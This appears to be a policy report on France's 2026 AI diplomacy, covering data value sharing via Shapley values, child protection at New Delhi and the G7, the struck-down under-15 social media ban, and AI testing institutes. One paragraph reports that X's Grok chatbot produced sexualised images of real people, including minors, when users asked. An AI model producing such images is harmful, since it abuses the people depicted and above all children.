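The new season's central idea is that the value AI creates should be shared fairly worldwide. The government cites a United Nations estimate that a handful of countries capture 80% of this value, while many others only use AI or supply raw data. It asked for tools that record where data comes from, estimate how much each contribution improves a model, and automatically send contributors a share of the value. To estimate each contribution's effect, it suggested methods based on the Shapley value, a game theory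 rule for dividing a joint result among those who produced it.

A dataset's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to a model's score across every order in which the datasets could be added. Suppose, using invented numbers, that dataset A alone gives a model 60 points on a test, B alone gives it 40, and both together give it 80.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
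| A first, then B | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| B first, then A | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Average | 50 | 30 | 80 |

Under simpler rules, the credits don't sum to the model's score. If each dataset got credit for its score alone, the total would be 100, which is more than the model achieves. If each got credit only for what the model would lose without it, the total would be 60, which is less. The datasets overlap by 20 points, and the Shapley value divides the overlap equally.

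The first practical difficulty is the amount of computation. Ten datasets can form 1,023 combinations, and the exact calculation requires a score for each, which could mean training 1,023 models. Twenty datasets can form over a million combinations, so any real system would have to estimate the result.

Cheating is also a problem. If A's owner enters an identical copy of A under another name, the two copies together receive about 53 points instead of 50, and B falls to about 27. The government therefore had good reason to ask for protection against fraud.

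The choice of test matters even more, because a dataset gets credit only for what the test measures. Recordings in a Kenyan language with few speakers might add almost nothing to a score on English questions, so those speakers would get almost nothing even if the calculation were perfectly fair.

Even a perfect measurement of contributions does not entitle contributors to payment. Suppose the model in the example earns €1,000 and its owner has agreed to give contributors 8%. A's supplier then receives €50 and B's €30. If the owner has made no such agreement, the Shapley values are the same but neither supplier receives anything. Payment requires a contract or law specifying who owes what share of which revenue, and the challenges impose neither on the companies that capture most of the value.

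France's one way to apply pressure is through public funding. The government said it would ask for information on "fair value share", alongside its usual criteria, when it assesses AI projects under France 2030. This would give companies seeking funding a reason to document their suppliers and perhaps to pay them better. So far, the government has set no minimum share.

Value sharing is also hard to reconcile with Current AI's approach. If a foundation lets anyone use datasets for free, there is no revenue to share, while a payment system has to track who uses what. Communities may reasonably want some free access and some payment, and Bdeir admits that none of her grantees has fully settled who owns the data.

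### The development agency's part

The French development agency, AFD, had been working on similar questions with India before the summit. On 28 January it held a half-day meeting in Paris for Indian, African and French participants, to prepare the summit's working group on economic growth and social good. The programme, *Building Bridges through AI*, lists sessions on AI that can run on limited power and equipment, on inclusion, and on international cooperation. It also lists CivicDataLab and InstaDeep, two organisers from the first Convergence season.

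Éléonore Caroit, a minister delegate at the foreign ministry, and Chappaz represented the government. Le Hénanff is not in the programme or the list of attendees in AFD's *Building bridges through AI*. Two days later she met the data-centre companies at Bercy.

AFD's *New Delhi summit calls for AI in the public interest* describes two of the agency's projects in India, both more modest than the language of the summits. In the Himalayan state of Himachal Pradesh, AFD is paying to improve the network that collects weather and river data, so that AI can help forecast floods and landslides and the authorities can warn the right villages to evacuate, with fewer false alarms. In Assam, it financed a forest and wildlife mapping system that uses AI to search satellite data for illegal felling. AFD has also created an index of countries' potential to attract AI investment.

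AFD's account gives no sums for the Indian projects, but other public figures suggest how much weight France gave to this strand. Its €100 million for Current AI is less than a thousandth of the €109 billion announced for AI investment in France at the same summit. The extra €655 million of public money that Lecornu released for AI in June 2026 is a fairer comparison, because investors expect a return on data centres and Current AI's funders do not. That is still more than six times France's contribution to the foundation. Public-interest funding on this scale can pay for a good flood-warning system or a speech dataset, but it is far too small to change which countries capture 80% of the value of AI, and giving hackathon winners a label won't change that either.

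## Child protection and AI safety cooperation in New Delhi and the G7

On 18 February 2026, the day before Macron addressed the summit, Le Hénanff spoke for France as guest of honour at a session on children and AI at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi. The session was part of RUSH, an Indo-French academic meeting that the French embassy coordinated. The Week's *RUSH 2026* (2026) lists the other speakers as Amit Shukla of the Indian foreign ministry, the philosopher Frédéric Worms, Gaurav Aggarwal of the telecoms company Reliance Jio and Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, with Chappaz as moderator.

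The Forum, a French organisation that works on global governance, reports a "high-level Franco-Indian session" with the same people in its *Recap of our Side Events at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). This is almost certainly the same event. According to the Forum, Le Hénanff used it to launch an international call for scientific contributions on AI and child protection, to inform France's work in the G7. Press reports collected by Ground News say the call concerned the risks of generative AI for minors, contributors could recommend better regulation, and France would present the conclusions during its G7 presidency. The headline on Le Monde's English site was "After Social Networks, France Wants to Protect Children From Chatbots".

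### The speech and the call for evidence

Le Hénanff took her main line from Macron: "Adolescents' brains are not for sale." She presented French policy as a sequence in which France required parental controls on devices in 2022 and age checks on pornographic websites in 2024, and in 2026 planned to make social networks verify ages to keep out children under 15. She promised to rely on scientific evidence in dealing with generative AI as well.

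Le Hénanff had already raised the subject in July 2023, when, as a deputy, she asked the government about "My AI", a chatbot that Snapchat had just given to all its users, whatever their age. In *Usage des agents conversationnels à intelligence artificielle par les mineurs*, she objected that the chatbot looked like a human contact, sat at the top of the message list and had access to the user's location. Only paying subscribers could remove it. The government took almost nine months to reply and referred her mainly to European law, under which Snapchat risked a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

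The G7 plan did not begin with Le Hénanff either. Ten days after she took office, Bouverot attended a conference in London and told Context that AI might repeat the harm social media had done to children. Bouverot said that national rules could not be enough against global companies, and that France planned to put the matter on the G7 agenda. Le Hénanff's contribution was to open the process and then chair the ministers' negotiations.

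iRAISE, a coalition on children and AI, was well placed to answer her call. The Paris Peace Forum and the organisation everyone.AI launched it at the Paris summit. Its experts include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025). Its first report, *Adolescents and Anthropomorphic AI*, came out in New Delhi. Mathilde Cerioli, its chief scientist, observes that teenagers will form a social relationship with AI whether or not developers intend it. She concludes that developers should work on how the model behaves, because its signals can direct a young person towards friends and critical thinking or towards more time with the chatbot.

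This is more useful than a general warning because researchers can test it. For instance, they can pose as a lonely fourteen-year-old and record how often a model suggests talking to someone else. The coalition later published a study of generative AI and child development, which Everyone.AI's *Shaping GenAI's Impact on Child Development* presents as a direct response to the French call. In June, under the label of the French presidency, it also launched a manifesto by 95 young people, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Protecting Children in the Age of AI* (2026). The call did produce some results, but much of the work came from a group that had shared the platform when Le Hénanff made the announcement.

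Child protection had meanwhile become more urgent because of a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot built into X. Around the New Year, users asked it to edit photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Grok produced such images, including some of minors. French ministers reported them to the Paris prosecutor, whose office was already investigating X, and investigators searched the company's Paris premises on 3 February. An age limit does little to prevent this kind of abuse, because the child in the picture need not have an account.

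### A ban that restores freedom?

The proposed age limit came from Laure Miller, a deputy in Macron's party. The Assembly had already approved her bill at first reading, in a night sitting that began on 26 January. The Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 26 janvier 2026* (2026) records that Le Hénanff took the floor after the vote. In New Delhi she denied that the age limit was "an authoritarian ban targeting young people". She said it was meant to defend them and restore their freedom by giving them back their lives away from screens and "conversational AI".

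Her argument depends on the idea that removing a service may leave a child freer. If a company designs a service so that a twelve-year-old finds it hard to stop scrolling, the child's continued use is weak evidence of a free choice. This is a reasonable argument against addictive design, but a much weaker one against services that lack it, such as a forum about chess.

At the same session, Shukla doubted that regulation alone would work in a country with hundreds of millions of mobile users. He agreed that algorithms trained for commercial gain affect children's brains, but preferred to give parents more control. India already has a system through which people consent to share their financial data, and he suggested something similar for social media, so that a parent could choose an algorithm that favours educational material. This would require platforms to open their feeds to outside algorithms,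 which they have little reason to do voluntarily, and it assumes that parents have time to choose. But it addresses the feed itself, which a ban would leave unchanged for everyone over 15.

A Sénat committee raised a different objection, warning that a flat ban risked being unconstitutional and ignored parental authority. The Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser, had found the same. But addressing that objection risked creating a conflict with European law. During the final negotiations, one parliamentarian described having to avoid both risks, according to a joint committee report published by the Sénat. The government and the Assembly chose to deal with the European risk first to avoid delaying the law further.

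Both houses passed the compromise on 21 July, the Senate by 243 votes to 2 and the Assembly by 279 to 81 (Loupia, 2026, *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux moins de 15 ans*). Platforms would have had to refuse new accounts to under-15s from 1 September and close existing ones within four months. Deputies from France Unbowed and the Socialists, including Pilato and Benbrahim, who had questioned Le Hénanff in January, then took the law to the Constitutional Council.

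On 14 August the Council struck out the ban. It accepted that protecting children from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud can justify limiting their access. Its reasons for rejecting this particular limit, in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), were as follows:

- The ban covered almost any platform where users meet and share content, whatever its features or dangers. Encyclopaedias and some educational and open-source sites were exempt, but hobby forums, mutual-help sites and sociable online games were not.
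- It applied to every child under 15, and parents had no way to lift or narrow it.
- It would have forced adults to prove their age too, without legal safeguards for their privacy.

The first reason undermines Le Hénanff's claim that the policy followed the evidence, because the judges found that the ban could cover services whose risks nobody had established. Her argument about freedom holds only for a narrower law. The definition also left out much of what had worried her in New Delhi, because it concerned platforms where users communicate with each other. The ban would have kept a thirteen-year-old off Snapchat, including its chatbot, but not off a chatbot with its own website.

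Macron asked the government to rewrite the text and submitted a new version to the European Union on 14 September. It would let children aged 13 to 15 use social networks with their parents' permission, according to Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux*. Macron wants parliament to adopt it by spring 2027, while former prime minister Gabriel Attal has called for a referendum, as Telecompaper's *French court blocks social media ban for under-15s* reports. The centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly, whose own bill the Senate had adopted in late 2025, complained to Carbonnet (2026), in *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux moins de 15 ans*, that the government had lost time by not starting from that text. She has a point, since the Senate's warning came so early. The new French position is also closer to Shukla's than the old one, since it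 lets parents decide.

### What the G7 ministers agreed

Le Hénanff chaired the meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris on 29 May. India attended as an invited country, along with Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland, according to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026).

In the G7's *Common Set of Principles*, the ministers adopted seven principles on protecting minors. They support age checks that respect privacy, protective default settings, parental controls, digital education, risk assessment by the services, and cooperation with researchers. They also call for preventing child sexual abuse material and criminal activity involving intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated images in both cases. The most demanding passage concerns recommendation systems, which "should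 not maximize minors' attention and engagement online", a requirement that would mean changing the product for a company that sells advertising.

The principles contain no minimum age, deadline or penalty. The ministers note that countries may apply them in their own ways, and they "call on" companies to put them into practice. Le Hénanff claimed much more at her press conference, where, according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), she said the declaration would let governments be "far more demanding" and leave platforms "no choice but to change their way of working". Companies do still have a choice, because they can ignore the text without penalty. The principles may still help a regulator argue that a practice falls below a standard shared by seven governments, including the United States, where most of the large platforms are based.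 In its *Note to Correspondents*, UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, asks for an implementation plan with clear timelines, which would put more pressure on companies to comply.

The broader set of G7 principles was new, but it builds on a 2021 G7 action plan against child sexual exploitation, and France and India had already included child safety online in their declaration of February 2025. Le Hénanff therefore overstated the change when she told the Assembly, a few days after the meeting, that child protection online had not had an international dimension before it.

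In the same answer, which the Assemblée nationale published, she named two other results: a common vision of open source and self-assessment tools for measuring AI maturity. The ministers' texts are more limited than her description. The G7's *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (2026) is a non-binding vocabulary reference that the ministers prepared with the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software. The document sorts models by what the developer releases free of charge, including the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

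| Label | What the developer releases | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for running and training the model, all training data | Open source |
| Open Source AI | The same, but with a detailed description of any data that the developer cannot share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and code for running the model | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and code for running the model | Restricts some uses, for example by purpose or country |

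The distinction matters for sovereignty, which Le Hénanff gave as one reason for wanting more openness. A French company that builds on a model in the last row may find that the licence forbids its use, even though the developer advertised the model as "open". The ministers agreed on what to call such a model, but did not agree to fund or favour the more open kinds.

The ministers' main declaration, the G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), describes the self-assessment tool as a questionnaire, developed with the OECD, that helps small businesses judge whether they have the knowledge and digital equipment to adopt AI. The tool doesn't test whether an AI system is safe.

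Le Hénanff achieved less on sustainability, the subject she had proposed to her counterparts before the January hearing. American objections largely limited the text to energy supply and the efficient use of resources. She conceded that it would be "highly ambitious" to expect precise action from Washington, but saw progress in the recognition that the issue needs discussion.

Cooperation on child protection went further. At Évian on 17 June, four months after the session in New Delhi, the G7 leaders asked providers of conversational AI to adopt default safety settings, parental controls and age checks for young users "in a timely manner". They also told their ministers to assess progress by the end of the year. The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) records that India supported the text, so the French and Indian governments had both backed the same requests about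 chatbots.

India, however, is not among the 18 states in a coalition on children's rights and AI that France launched with Spain and Kenya on 10 July, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026). Neither are the United States, Britain or Germany. Chappaz opened the launch meeting, and the ministry's account doesn't mention Le Hénanff.

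### Severe risks and the institutes that test for them

"Secure AI" was officially the first priority of the G7 digital meeting. The ministers acknowledged that criminals or hostile groups may misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They praised the Hiroshima process, a G7 scheme begun in 2023 under which companies voluntarily report how they manage risk. They also promised to start discussions with the OECD and members of an international network of government testing bodies on making risk assessment methods easier to compare.

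The declaration contains no reference to loss of human control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and no commitment to test models before release. In February the French presidency had said it wanted to work towards a global consensus on AI safety, and a promise to discuss comparability is a small step in that direction.

France's member of the testing network is INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. The government created it in January 2025, days before the Paris summit, to analyse risks to national security, support regulation and evaluate how well and how reliably models perform. It is a federation of four existing bodies:

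- ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency behind the SecNumCloud label
- Inria, the computer science institute
- LNE, the national testing and measurement laboratory
- PEReN, a state team that analyses digital platforms

INESIA has no legal structure of its own, so it relies on the staff and equipment of its four members. This avoids building a new agency, but testing advanced models has to compete with the members' other work for those resources. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise jointly steer INESIA, which brings part of its work close to Le Hénanff's own post.

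The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the summits did. France took part in two of its joint exercises in 2025. In one, the institutes checked whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages. This can be valuable to a country like France, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in French. In the other, they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and weaknesses in cybersecurity. The network has so far mainly produced better testing methods, and an institute that finds a dangerous capability has no power to keep the model off the market. India was not a founding member, which left the Franco-Indian partnership without an obvious channel for this kind of work.

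France also contributes to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments commissioned the report at Bletchley, and France is one of about thirty countries that nominate experts to its advisory panel. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. The report covers misuse, malfunctions and loss of control in some detail, but by design it recommends no policies.

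Le Hénanff has said little on record about any of this. Reports of her New Delhi speech and her G7 press conference contain nothing on dangerous capabilities or loss of control. In the Assembly, Isabelle Rauch, a deputy from Le Hénanff's party, put AI security first in her list of what the G7 meeting had covered. Le Hénanff answered that she would mention only the strategic results, and chose open source, the self-assessment tools and child protection.

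### The New Delhi declaration and its critics

The New Delhi summit ended with a non-binding declaration, which 89 countries signed according to Renewable Matter (2026), an Italian sustainability magazine. That is about 50% more than signed in Paris, and they include the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris text. The declaration has seven headings, called "chakras", including one on safe and trusted AI and another on wider access to AI resources.

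The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French think tank on the major risks of AI, was scathing. Its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* points out that the signatories described the measures under every heading as voluntary, and that "voluntary" appears 15 times in the text, more than any other word except "AI". CeSIA contrasts this with what company leaders were asking for at about the same time. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, and Amodei of Anthropic raised the possibility of an enforceable treaty that China would also sign. CeSIA wants states to agree on "red lines" that no developer may cross, and on inspections to check compliance.

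It attributes part of the weakness to Washington, since Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had repeated in New Delhi that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States would probably have signed only a voluntary text. CeSIA replies, correctly, that other countries can go ahead without the United States, but inspections would accomplish much less if they excluded the country where most of the leading developers work.

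The best argument for India's emphasis on access and use is that most of the signatories have little computing power and no company that trains advanced models, so rules for such companies require nothing of them and benefit them only indirectly. They currently lack affordable AI in their own languages for clinics, schools and farms. Shukla argued in New Delhi that India sees AI as a tool for development and that this works only if the systems are "safe and trusted". On that view, safety is a condition of use and doesn't need its own summit. Bringing 89 countries together on access may also make it easier to ask them for more later. Switzerland, which will host the next summit in 2027, has said it wants to return to governance.

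The argument's weakness is that access and severe risk are hard to separate. A more capable model is more useful to clinics and schools, but also to criminals. For example, countries that had signed for wider access in February lost some of it in June, when Washington cut it off on national security grounds.
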